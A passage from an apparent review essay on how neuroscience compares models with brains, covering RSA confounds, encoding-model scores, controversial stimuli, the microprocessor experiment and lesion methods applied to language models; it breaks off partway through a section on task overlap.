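Standard RSA involves no fitting, so it avoids this problem, but two systems can treat the same pictures as alike for different reasons. Suppose one system responds only to how shiny an object is and the other only to its shape. If the shiny objects in the test happen to be round (balloons and light bulbs, for example) and the dull ones are not, both systems will group the pictures the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a second-order confound. An ordinary confound is a feature that goes along with the category, whereas in a second-order confound the distances between categories on one feature also match the distances on another.

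In an extreme test, they added a single coloured pixel to each training picture, in a position that indicated its category. A network trained on these pictures learned to rely only on the pixel. It classified pictures perfectly with the pixel and performed near chance without it. They had placed the pixels close together for categories that a normal network treats as similar, such as cats and dogs. On pictures with the added pixel, the RSA score between this network and a normal one was about as high as the score between two normal networks. When the pixel positions did not follow the normal network's similarities, the score was much lower.

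Dujmović and colleagues did the same with recordings from monkey IT, using a small patch in place of a pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' IT responses as well as a network trained on normal photographs did. This result is somewhat contrived, because they used those same responses to position the patches. Their test with human IT is more worrying, because they positioned the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories. Pixels for living things were closer to one another than to those for objects, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies. The network that relied on the pixels again scored as well as a normal one. In an ordinary set of photographs, colour, texture or any other feature that roughly follows the same hierarchy could produce a similar match. Nobody has shown that existing RSA scores arise this way, and Dujmović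 and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to find the confound responsible.

RSA can also make equivalent systems look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four model neurons whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. If the four test directions match the preferred directions, each stimulus activates a different neuron, and the similarity between any two stimuli is zero. If all the preferred directions turn by 45 degrees, neighbouring stimuli activate one neuron in common, and their similarity rises to 0.5, where 1 is a stimulus's similarity with itself. A later stage can read off the direction perfectly from either set of neurons.

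Encoding models are also open to confounds. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) reused a Brain-Score dataset in which monkeys saw objects on unrelated backgrounds. They showed four networks the same object at the same angle but on a different background from the one the monkey had seen. The networks' predictions of IT responses became less than half as good. Much of the score therefore came from the background, even though Brain-Score uses these data to rank models of object recognition.

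Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) reply in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that IT neurons encode more than an object's category, and that a good model of IT should predict that part of their responses too. This is a fair defence of the score as a measure of similarity to IT, but a high score still doesn't show that a network recognises objects the way a monkey does.

### Stimuli that make models disagree

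If two models make the same predictions for every picture in an experiment, no amount of data will separate them. Researchers can instead generate controversial stimuli, which are pictures or sentences for which the models predict different responses. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, essentially designed their stimuli to pass a model recovery test. For each model m, they calculated

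advantage of m = m's score on data from m − best rival's score on data from m

A program then adjusted computer-generated faces to increase these advantages. It gave extra weight to any model with a negative advantage, meaning that a rival would beat that model on its own data.

The six models had the same basic architecture but different training. One classified objects, two identified faces, and two compressed and reconstructed pictures of faces. The sixth did inverse rendering, which means working out the shape, texture and lighting that a graphics program had used to draw a face. Ninety people judged how different the two faces in each pair looked, with 30 people for each of three sets of pairs. No model stood out on random pairs, or on pairs chosen to range from identical to very different. On the controversial pairs, the inverse rendering model matched people's judgments significantly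 better than the other five did. However, it had an advantage because the test faces came from the same graphics program it had learned to invert.

*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 864 people and more kinds of faces. All six models tied on random pairs of synthetic faces seen from the front, but controversial pairs separated them. On photorealistic faces from a different generator, the model trained to identify real people did best, even with random pairs. The inverse-rendering model still did well on synthetic faces at varied angles. Controversial stimuli can therefore reveal differences that random ones don't. But the best model still depends on the kind of picture, so one set of faces is not enough to settle what human face perception is optimised for.

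### Other brains as the standard

A ranking has a winner even when every model in it is poor. Feather and colleagues propose an absolute standard, the NeuroAI Turing Test, in which a model should differ from brains no more than brains differ from one another. Let M(X, Y) be any measure of the distance between two sets of responses to the same stimuli. Researchers calculate two sets of distances:

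between brains: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of individuals i and j

between model and brains: M(X_model, Xᵢ) for every individual i

The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A model of a whole organism must also pass the same test on behaviour.

A model's similarity to a brain can be compared with the similarity between two animals' brains. Because brains differ between animals, this standard is typically lower than a noise ceiling based on repeated recordings from one animal, so current models look better against it. Feather and colleagues report that the best models reach about 90% of the similarity between animals in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex and mouse visual cortex. Models still fall well short for hearing, language and part of the monkey's frontal cortex.

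A model passes when researchers fail to find a difference, which is more likely with noisy data or few animals. With two monkeys, there is only one pair of brains to compare. Feather and colleagues accept this and treat a pass as a sign that the field needs a harder dataset. They also let researchers choose the measure, M, partly so that nobody can train a model to beat one fixed score. But a pass with a very flexible measure has all the weaknesses that Avitan and Golan found.

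*Only Brains Align with Brains*, for example, compares 47 vision models with fMRI from ten people who watched more than 1,000 short video clips. With linear regression, the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every visual region, but with RSA they did not. Several quite different models also practically tied for first in most regions.

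The paper adds a test based on how brain regions relate to one another. Activity in one person's V1 most closely resembles activity in another person's V1, followed by V2 and then regions further along. Each region has its own list of similarities, which is much the same from person to person, so a model that matches V1 should also reproduce V1's list. Suppose one person's V1 has similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 to another person's V1, V2 and a later region, and a model has similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 to the same three regions. The model matches V1 as well as another person's V1 does, but the correlation between the two lists is about −0.5 because the model resembles the later region even more than it resembles V1.

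None of the 47 models reproduced these patterns as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn from video and had the highest ordinary scores overall, reproduced them poorly in most regions. The paper requires a good score on both tests because a correlation ignores the average level, so a model could have the right pattern and still be a weak match everywhere. This requirement left far fewer candidates for most regions.

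Researchers can also look at which parts of a region's response a model predicts. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used repeated scans of eight people to find the activity patterns that reliably recur across a visual region. They then checked which of these patterns each model's predictions contained, using predictions from other people's brains as the reference. In some cases, a trained network and one with random weights had similar accuracy but recovered different patterns. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) instead limits how many units the regression may use. This distinguishes networks that could otherwise make identical predictions for a neuron, such as one with a single unit that behaves like the neuron and one that needs a mixture of all its units.

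### Tools and explanations

A model that fails these tests may still be useful. *Only Brains Align with Brains* distinguishes a tool, which has to predict the brain's responses, from a computational model, which has to work similarly to the brain. An earlier version of its abstract suggests that prediction may be enough for a digital twin. Feather and colleagues point to brain–computer interfaces, where a model that reliably predicts a particular person's responses can help choose the stimulation. If two networks predict those responses equally well, an engineer can use either.

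The distinction is sound, but a tool also has to work under the conditions in which it is used. The encoding models that Malhotra and Bowers tested did well on the original pictures but lost more than half their accuracy when the backgrounds no longer matched. Anyone who wants to use a digital twin to choose new pictures should test it on pictures unlike those used to build it, as Wang and colleagues did with their mouse model. Arguing that the visual system is recurrent because CORnet-S scored highest requires a model recovery test to check that ResNet18 would not have produced the same result.

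## The microprocessor experiment and what counts as understanding

A model recovery test checks one method, the comparison of candidate models, on data from a known source. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested many of neuroscience's usual methods in a similar way, by using them to analyze a computer chip that engineers understand completely. Many of the results resembled published findings about brains, but they explained very little about how the chip works.

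### A radio and a computer

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), an essay about cell biology, inspired the microprocessor experiment. Lazebnik followed a teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, and imagined how biologists would repair his broken transistor radio, which had about a hundred components. They would buy many identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, to see which damage stopped the music. In the story, one laboratory finds that the radio needs a long metal object, evidently the aerial, and names it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that some radios need a graphite object instead. The two groups argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object matters.

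All of these findings are correct, and they would let the biologists repair a radio with a visibly burnt part. But if several parts were out of tune, nothing in their appearance or connections would show it. Lazebnik thought a trained repairman could still fix the radio, because engineers have a formal language. A circuit diagram gives the quantities that an engineer needs to calculate what the circuit will do, whereas biologists tend to draw a favourite protein with arrows to everything else. (His own radio stayed broken, partly because its diagram was lost.)

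In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) tells a similar story about neuroscientists who come across a computer. One of them puts an EEG cap on the circuit board. Others build a heat camera and find that opening a file activates a "network" of the processor, memory and disk. A neurophysiologist pushes an electrode into the processor, finds a spot that responds to certain numbers, and concludes that it is a number area. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers and shows that the display needs the video card to work. The heat researchers even learn to diagnose broken disk controllers, so their work has practical value. But none of them could build a computer from what they know. Brown concludes that neuroscience needs a shared theory of mechanisms, and that experimenters need to know it.

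Lazebnik and Brown invented the results in their stories, so a sceptic could say that they had rigged them, but Jonas and Kording actually ran the analyses.

### What a good explanation would look like

We know what they should have found, because computer science students learn how a processor works. A processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts of the chip on and off. Each register holds one byte, and the arithmetic logic unit does sums on the registers' contents. The results go back to the registers or out to memory.

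Inside the arithmetic logic unit are adders. The simplest kind takes two binary digits, A and B, and produces a sum and a carry:

| A | B | Carry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is 1 + 1 = 2, which is 10 in binary. An engineer can build this from NAND gates, small groups of transistors whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1:

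n = NAND(A, B)

sum = NAND(NAND(A, n), NAND(B, n))

carry = NAND(n, n)

If A and B are both 1, then n is 0, both inner gates in the second line give 1, and the sum is 0. The carry is NAND(0, 0), which is 1, as in the table. To add longer numbers, the chip needs one adder per column, and each adder also takes in the carry from the column to its right. Adding 3 and 1, or 011 and 001 in binary, gives 0 carry 1 in the right-hand column, 0 carry 1 in the middle and 1 on the left, so the answer is 100, which is 4.

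This explanation goes from transistors to gates, then to an adder, then to arithmetic, and at each step we can see why the parts produce the whole. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's methods would lead towards this kind of explanation.

By Lazebnik's standard, you understand a system when you can fix a broken one. Jonas and Kording extend this standard to parts of a system. For them, you understand a brain region if you can describe its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other so accurately that an artificial component could replace it.

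The other standard comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which to explain a system that processes information. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe them as follows:

- The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution is.
- The algorithmic level covers which representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution.
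- The implementation level covers how physical parts carry out those steps.

Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, the register's problem is addition, which is defined by a set of shoppers' expectations, such as that the total will be the same whatever order the cashier scans the items in. The adder's algorithm is to work column by column in binary and pass on the carry, and its implementation is the gates. A mechanical register could solve the same problem with decimal digits and toothed wheels.

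An explanation at one level can be useful without the others. Language models learn to predict the next token, so we can expect, without looking inside them, that they will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, which is rarer in ordinary text.

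The two standards can give different results. The biologist who swaps a burnt part can fix the radio without being able to explain how it works. Similarly, a very accurate digital twin of a brain region might be good enough to replace that region even if its makers don't know what algorithm the region uses. Marr's standard is therefore more demanding for anyone who wants an explanation, and it is closer to the one Jonas and Kording use to judge their own results.

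### Neuroscience on a chip

The chip was the MOS 6502, released in 1975 and used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Atari's games console used a nearly identical version. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out from the pictures how 3,510 transistors connect. Their simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment.

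Jonas and Kording used a faster version of the simulation to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, and treated the three games as three behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games and had no joystick, so it covered only the chip starting up each game.

Jonas and Kording began with the chip's wiring. An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections had already been applied to the part of the chip containing three of the registers. It put transistors that store a value in one group and transistors that control traffic between the registers and a shared set of wires in another. Two more groups were mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, so a neuroscientist who took these groups for cell types would be mistaken. But the groups do reflect what the transistors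 do, and a patient engineer could probably build on them. Jonas and Kording object that no algorithm exists to identify the adder from these groups.

Next they lesioned the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on. If the chip could no longer draw the first frame of a game, they counted that game as lost.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 |
| One game lost | 186 |
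| Two games lost | 200 |
| All three games lost | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one count is presumably off by one.) A transistor belongs to something like an adder, which any program can use, so it would be misleading to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might. A lesion that stops only Donkey Kong probably hits a circuit that the other two games don't need while they start up, and adding a fourth game could change the list considerably. The 1,565 harmless lesions are also hard to interpret, since forcing a transistor to stay on changes nothing if it would have been on anyway.

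To treat transistors like neurons, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike. They plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn, much as a neuroscientist plots a cell's response to the angle of an edge. A few transistors were strongly tuned to a certain brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. Their activity and the picture probably both differ between stages of the game, which is enough to produce a smooth tuning curve.

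Pairs of transistors were only very weakly correlated, which suggests that they act more or less independently. But when Jonas and Kording looked at 64 transistors together, the number that spiked at the same moment was nothing like what independence predicts. There is a simple reason why weak correlations can add up. If n transistors have the same variance, σ², and every pair has the same correlation, r, then

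Var(total activity) = nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)r]

When 64 transistors have a pairwise correlation of just 0.05, the variance of their total activity is about four times what it would be if they were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation in real neurons, and have often hoped to learn from it how neurons interact. Transistors also produce this combination, even though they interact in a very simple way.

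Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching within several regions of the chip, to imitate fMRI and other recordings that sum over many cells. Each region had its own rhythms, and their power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, as it does in brain recordings. Researchers often take that pattern as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself near a tipping point between order and disorder, but it is very hard to describe a processor that way. The rhythms are by-products of the computation and carry little information about how data move through the chip.

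Neuroscientists use Granger causality to estimate which regions influence which. The method compares two predictions of a signal Y, one from its own past and one that also uses the past of another signal, X:

Yₜ = Σₖ aₖYₜ₋ₖ + eₜ

Yₜ = Σₖ cₖYₜ₋ₖ + Σₖ dₖXₜ₋ₖ + uₜ

If the errors u are reliably smaller than the errors e, X "Granger-causes" Y. Jonas and Kording applied a version that also takes the other regions into account, and some of the influences it found were real. For example, the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about the last result, and the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall the method missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

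Researchers have also used the chip to measure how bad such errors are. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, disturbed one transistor at a time, recorded which others changed almost immediately, and treated those as its true effects. True cause-and-effect pairs were rare, about 300 out of 36,000 in one stretch of Donkey Kong. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect method and about equal to the share of true pairs for random guessing. Granger causality averaged 0.13, the same as plain correlation. A transformer trained on known pairs from one half of the chip averaged 0.48 on the other half, and did about as well on the two games it had not been trained on.

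Jonas and Kording had hoped the chip would be used this way, to find out which methods work and improve them. But researchers have to supply the known pairs, which in a brain would take an enormous number of stimulation experiments. Wang and Kording also found that the wiring alone does not determine how much one transistor affects others. Disturbing one well-connected transistor changed no others at that moment, while disturbing a second affected a large part of the chip at one time and almost nothing at a different time.

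Finally, Jonas and Kording used the recordings of all 3,510 transistors at once. With so many signals, neuroscientists look for a few patterns that account for most of the activity. Non-negative matrix factorisation does this by approximating the table of activity, X, as a product:

X ≈ WH

Here H contains the time courses of a few patterns, W gives each transistor's share in each pattern, and neither contains negative numbers. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because six gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals they knew were important in the chip. Some patterns followed the clock, which synchronizes the chip's parts, and one followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

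They play this result down, but an investigator who knew nothing about computers would be glad to learn that the chip has a clock. Without the list of 25 signals, though, the investigator would have only six unlabelled curves and would need some other way to find out what each was for. Even with the clock and the read-write signal correctly labelled, the investigator would not know that the chip can add.

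### From the chip to the brain

The argument that made the paper controversial has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Neuroscience's standard methods failed to explain a chip that we understand, even with complete and noise-free data.
2. Brains are no easier than the chip in the respects that matter to these methods.
3. So the methods will probably fail to explain brains, however much data neuroscientists collect.

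Lazebnik had already argued similarly that an approach which works badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one.

Whether the methods failed depends partly on whether Jonas and Kording gave them a fair chance. Some of the audience at an MIT workshop told Jonas that he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Jonas and Kording wrote that they were testing the "naïve use" of the methods. Starting up a video game involves most of what a processor can do, and whether it drew a frame is a very coarse measure of behaviour. A good experimenter would compare two tasks that differ in one respect, as neuroscientists do when they compare sentences with nonwords to locate the language network. On the chip, this might mean running two programs that are identical except that one adds two numbers and the other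 copies them.

Jonas and Kording agree that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been repeating one mathematical operation. They chose not to write such programs because neuroscientists can't make a brain do only one thing at a time. That is true, but two tasks can still be compared if everything else the brain does is about the same in both. So their experiment tested lesions with badly chosen tasks.

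They also left out some useful methods. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster describes how an investigator could stimulate small groups of transistors directly and record the output. The investigator would start with single transistors, work out the basic gates and then a small circuit like an adder, and finally use the wiring diagram to fit the pieces together. This seems right, so neuroscience's methods as a whole might do better on the chip than the ones used in the paper. Benster thinks the brain would be harder, because an engineer can tell where an adder ends, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether they form a hierarchy.

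Another complaint is that Jonas and Kording ran their analyses without any hypothesis about what the chip does. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the missing ingredient is a theory of function rather than more data. Jonas and Kording would probably agree, since they say they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, which takes up their challenge in the fruit fly, illustrates how much a hypothesis helps. It studies the circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing. The paper works out the circuit's effective layout, then finds connection strengths that would make it act as a ring attractor, a loop of neurons where one patch of activity persists and shifts as the animal turns. This approach was possible because someone had already thought of ring attractors,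 and for most of the human brain there is no comparable idea to start from.

The second premise has drawn more criticism. In Science News, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in how they respond to the same situation, have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and evolved rather than being designed. He also points out that a chip's software is separate from its hardware, whereas in a brain the two are the same and change with everything the animal learns.

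Some of these differences make brains harder to study. If a spare circuit takes over after a lesion, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the damaged part did nothing. Variable responses also add noise. Jonas and Kording similarly argue that their chip should have been easier to study, because it is small, deterministic and built from one kind of part.

However, the separation of software and hardware supports Sejnowski's view. A game's program sits in memory outside the processor, so looking for Donkey Kong among the processor's transistors was unlikely to work. A person's knowledge of English is in the connections of their brain, and damage to particular areas can take away language while leaving much of their reasoning intact. Lesions to a brain can therefore reveal a division of labour that a general-purpose chip doesn't have. Their effects may also be more informative. Benster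 describes an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae. The fish kept swimming, but some swam less vigorously, and others swam more often after losing an area that researchers had thought important for swimming.

Jonas and Kording accept that we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but they see little reason to expect their methods to be more meaningful when applied to brains. There is some reason to expect this of lesions, but it is harder to find one for tuning curves and rhythms.

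A more modest conclusion survives most of these objections. The chip produced tuning curves, power laws and weak pairwise correlations without the mechanisms that neuroscientists tend to infer from them. How strongly a result supports a hypothesis depends on how often the result would occur if the hypothesis were false:

new odds = old odds × P(result | hypothesis true) / P(result | hypothesis false)

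Suppose 90% of systems near a tipping point have a power-law spectrum, but so do 60% of other complex systems. Finding a power-law spectrum would then multiply the odds of a tipping point by only 1.5. One chip with such a spectrum shows that the second figure isn't zero, though not how large it is. This holds whether or not a chip is much like a brain, and it gives researchers a reason to check what else could produce a pattern before they infer a mechanism from it.

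### Trained networks as the test

Researchers could answer the objection that the chip is too unlike a brain by repeating the exercise on something more similar. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using trained networks. Like brains, they have many simple units working in parallel, and some of them predict brain recordings reasonably well. They need not work as the brain does, as long as their activity meets the method's assumptions. A method that is valid for two different animals can show that the animals solve a task differently, and a method validated on networks could likewise show that the brain works differently from them.

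Some methods don't meet that condition. Most networks always respond to the same input in exactly the same way, so a researcher who wanted to study the noise that neurons share would have to add some, and the result would depend on how they added it. Rhythms and averaged local activity are also hard to reproduce in a network. The chip may still be the better test of such methods.

The main difficulty is that nobody has the right answer to compare with. An engineer can look up the 6502's adder, but the people who trained a network usually don't know what algorithm it uses. Lindsay considers this an advantage. Researchers who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing, and artificial test data tend to contain the tidy mechanisms that people already expect. She suggests judging a method by what she calls experimentally-validated understanding. The researcher uses the method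 to form a hypothesis about the network, derives a prediction from it, and tests the prediction with a new experiment on the same network. There are four possible outcomes, from worst to best:

1. The analysis finds nothing, or nothing that anyone can interpret.
2. It gives some intuition, but not enough to suggest an experiment.
3. It suggests a clear experiment.
4. The experiment confirms what the analysis suggested.

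Lindsay illustrates this with a network that classifies handwritten digits despite various kinds of visual noise. A researcher can use demixed PCA to look for directions in the network's activity that vary only with the digit or only with the type of noise. If the analysis finds them, the researcher can delete the noise directions and run the network again. Accuracy should go up if the hypothesis is right. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and report every result, because published papers seldom include analyses that produced no useful result.

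This was a proposal with a hypothetical example. The evidence Lindsay had in 2022 came from separate studies. Several had found that how selectively a unit responds is a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it, and The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* reports a similar result from her own group. Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found that representational similarity in recurrent networks depends partly on features unrelated to the networks' function, while some measures of how activity changes over time were more consistent. Recovery tests by Han and colleagues later revealed weaknesses in regression too. Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau have since made the case again in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, arguing that networks would provide a much-needed test of neuroscience's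 methods.

Her answer to the missing ground truth works best when a method suggests something false about a network, because a follow-up experiment is easy to run and has a good chance of exposing the error. But a confirmed prediction can fit more than one explanation. For example, deleting the noise directions might improve accuracy just because it makes the activity simpler for later layers, and several different algorithms would predict that improvement. And if a method finds nothing in a network, we can't tell whether it missed the mechanism or there was no simple mechanism to find. On the chip we can tell, because we know that the adders were there and that none of the analyses found them. A sensible programme would use both kinds of test, along with networks whose weights someone had set by hand to run a known algorithm.

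Trained networks may also lack an explanation as neat as the adder's. The 6502 divides into gates, adders and registers because the small team that designed it needed to keep track of what each part did. Gradient descent doesn't require a network to have parts that people can follow. Lindsay cites researchers who doubt that anyone will find a compact account of what a network or a brain does, including Kording, in a 2019 paper with Timothy Lillicrap. On this view, neuroscientists should instead describe the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, as Richards and colleagues recommend.

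Lindsay thinks we can reasonably expect at least some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activations. In her example from vision, researchers describe the object-recognition pathway as gradually "untangling" its responses, so that pictures of one object become easier to separate from pictures of another. This description is vaguer than a circuit diagram and would not help anyone repair a damaged visual cortex, but researchers can use it to predict what each stage should do to the responses, then test those predictions in a network by changing one layer at a time.

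## Lesions in artificial networks

Researchers lesion a network by disabling part of it to see what fails, which machine-learning papers usually call ablation. Studying lesions is one of the oldest ways to find out what a part of the brain does. Neurologists have to work with whatever damage a stroke or an accident has left, while researchers studying an artificial network can choose exactly which units to lesion. They also have to decide what to replace a unit's normal activation with, and their choice can change the result.

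### Zero, mean and replacement lesions

Suppose one unit helps a language model choose between "is" and "are". Its activation is 5.4 when the subject is plural, 4.6 when the subject is singular, and 5 on average over a large collection of text. A researcher who wants to lesion this unit while the model processes a sentence with a plural subject has three main options.

| Lesion | New activation | Change |
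|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5.4 |
| Mean | 5, the average over many texts | −0.4 |
| Replacement | 4.6, the value for the singular version | −0.8 |

A zero lesion makes sense only if an activation of zero means "no signal", as silence might in a neuron. But this unit never comes near zero in normal use, so the lesion gives later layers an input unlike any they had in training. If the model then makes mistakes, the cause may be the strange input rather than the missing information about number.

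A zero lesion can also make an unimportant unit look important. Another unit might have an activation of 3 for every sentence, and later layers might have adjusted to this constant. Setting the unit to zero could then ruin the model's grammar, even though a unit that never changes carries no information. The Transmitter's essay *Trading places* uses the term "localization illusions" for results like this, in which an intervention wrongly ties part of a network to a function. A mean lesion would leave this unit unchanged.

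Mean lesions rely on the average being a neutral value. That works for the "is/are" unit, but a unit that is 0 half the time and 10 the other half never takes its average value of 5. Setting a thousand units to their averages at once also creates a combination that probably no real sentence produces.

A replacement lesion swaps each unit's activation for its activation on a matched input that has a different right answer, so each unit gets a value that the network itself produced. For this reason, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) chose it for their main experiments in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. The method relies on the two inputs differing only in the respect under study. It also gives the network wrong information rather than none, which tends to cause more errors, and it can't reveal anything that the unit does equally for both inputs.

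Researchers can damage weights instead of activations. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, overwrite the weights of selected parts with random numbers. They argue that silencing a part imitates an injury poorly, because damaged brain tissue often stays active without working properly. Other groups set a random share of the weights to zero or multiply them by noise. These methods are all fairly blunt, because they change what the damaged part does for every input.

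### Attribution patching

The models that Han and colleagues studied have between 1.3 and 2.5 million units inside their feed-forward parts. Replacing them one at a time would take over a million runs for every sentence. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements together, using the same kind of gradient that trains a network:

attribution = (activation on original input − activation on alternative input) × gradient of the output measure

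For the sentence "The keys on the table …", the output measure could be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The gradient is how fast this measure rises as the unit's activation rises. The activation of the "is/are" unit differs by 5.4 − 4.6 = 0.8 between the plural and singular versions. If the gradient is 1.5, replacing the plural activation with the singular one should reduce the model's preference for "are" by about 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. A unit gets a high attribution only if its activation differs between the two inputs and the model's answer depends on that activation.

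The estimate treats the network's response as a straight line, so it can be badly wrong. Suppose two units each send 1 to a later unit whose output can't go above 1. The later unit receives 2, so a small change to either input makes no difference. Both gradients, and therefore both attributions, are zero, yet removing the two units together would cut the output from 1 to 0. Researchers therefore usually follow attribution patching with real lesions of the units it picks out, as Han and colleagues did, but those lesions can't identify units that the patching missed.

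### What a double dissociation proves

Neuropsychologists rely heavily on double dissociations. If a stroke ruins someone's grammar and spares their arithmetic, grammar may just be more fragile, so that any damage would affect it first. A second patient with poor arithmetic and good grammar makes this explanation much less likely. Neuropsychologists have often concluded from such pairs of patients that the two abilities depend on separate modules.

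Work on small artificial networks showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice lesioned a network that turned a word's letters into its meaning. The damaged network reproduced the errors of deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people may read a word as another with a related meaning. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) recounts how David Plaut and Shallice found in 1993 that graded damage could produce crossed deficits without separate modules. Damaging one pathway made abstract words harder to read than concrete ones, and severe damage to another made concrete words harder, although the network used both pathways for both kinds of word.

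It is easy to see how this can happen. Let p and q be the shares of two parts of a network that still work, and suppose that both parts contribute to both tasks:

score on task A = 0.8p + 0.2q

score on task B = 0.2p + 0.8q

With no damage, both scores are 1. Destroying half of the first part (p = 0.5) lowers the score on task A to 0.6 but the score on task B only to 0.9. Destroying half of the second part lowers B to 0.6 and A only to 0.9. If a clinician counts any score below 0.8 as an impairment, this is a classic double dissociation, even though both tasks use both parts.

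A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that two abilities rely on the parts of a system to different degrees. The case for separate modules is stronger if each lesion leaves the other ability almost intact, even as the lesion grows. Testing many tasks also helps, because two tasks may differ in many ways.

### Language units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, chose which units to lesion with a localiser, the test neuroscientists use to find the language network in a person's brain. They ran 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords, all twelve items long, through 18 language models. For each unit they calculated

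t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation for sentences, and m₂ and s₂ are those for nonwords. The units with the highest t were the model's "language network". In a model such as LLaMA-3-8B, which has 131,072 units by their count, the top 1% is about 1,300 units.

These units behaved somewhat like the brain's language areas, responding most to sentences and much less to arithmetic and computer code. In tests on ten models, lesioning even the top 0.125% (about 160 units in LLaMA-3-8B) produced a large drop in performance on grammar and language understanding, with a standardised effect of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With 1% of the language units lesioned, one model continued "The quick brown fox" with little but the word "fool" repeated, but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when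 1% of random units were lesioned instead.

The comparison with random units shows that the number of lesioned units wasn't the cause, but not that the damage was specific to language. A model that can only write "fool" would fail any task with a written answer. A person with damaged language areas can show us an answer without words, so we can check whether their arithmetic was spared. A language model both receives and answers arithmetic problems as text, so it's harder to find a task that such a severe lesion could spare.

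AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted two more localisers from neuroscience, one for demanding reasoning and one for thinking about other people's beliefs, but these worked less well. Lesioning the reasoning units did more harm than lesioning random units in only three of the ten models, and lesioning the social units did so in only four. One possible reason is that a localiser selects units by how they respond, and a unit can respond strongly to hard problems without contributing to the answer.

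### Forty-six tasks

Han and colleagues instead chose units by their estimated effect on the answer, and found much clearer divisions. They put together 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of matched pairs of prompts with different right answers. In one social task, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the task is to identify how he feels. They used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of units for each task in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

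They then measured the overlap between every two tasks:

overlap = units in both sets / units in either set

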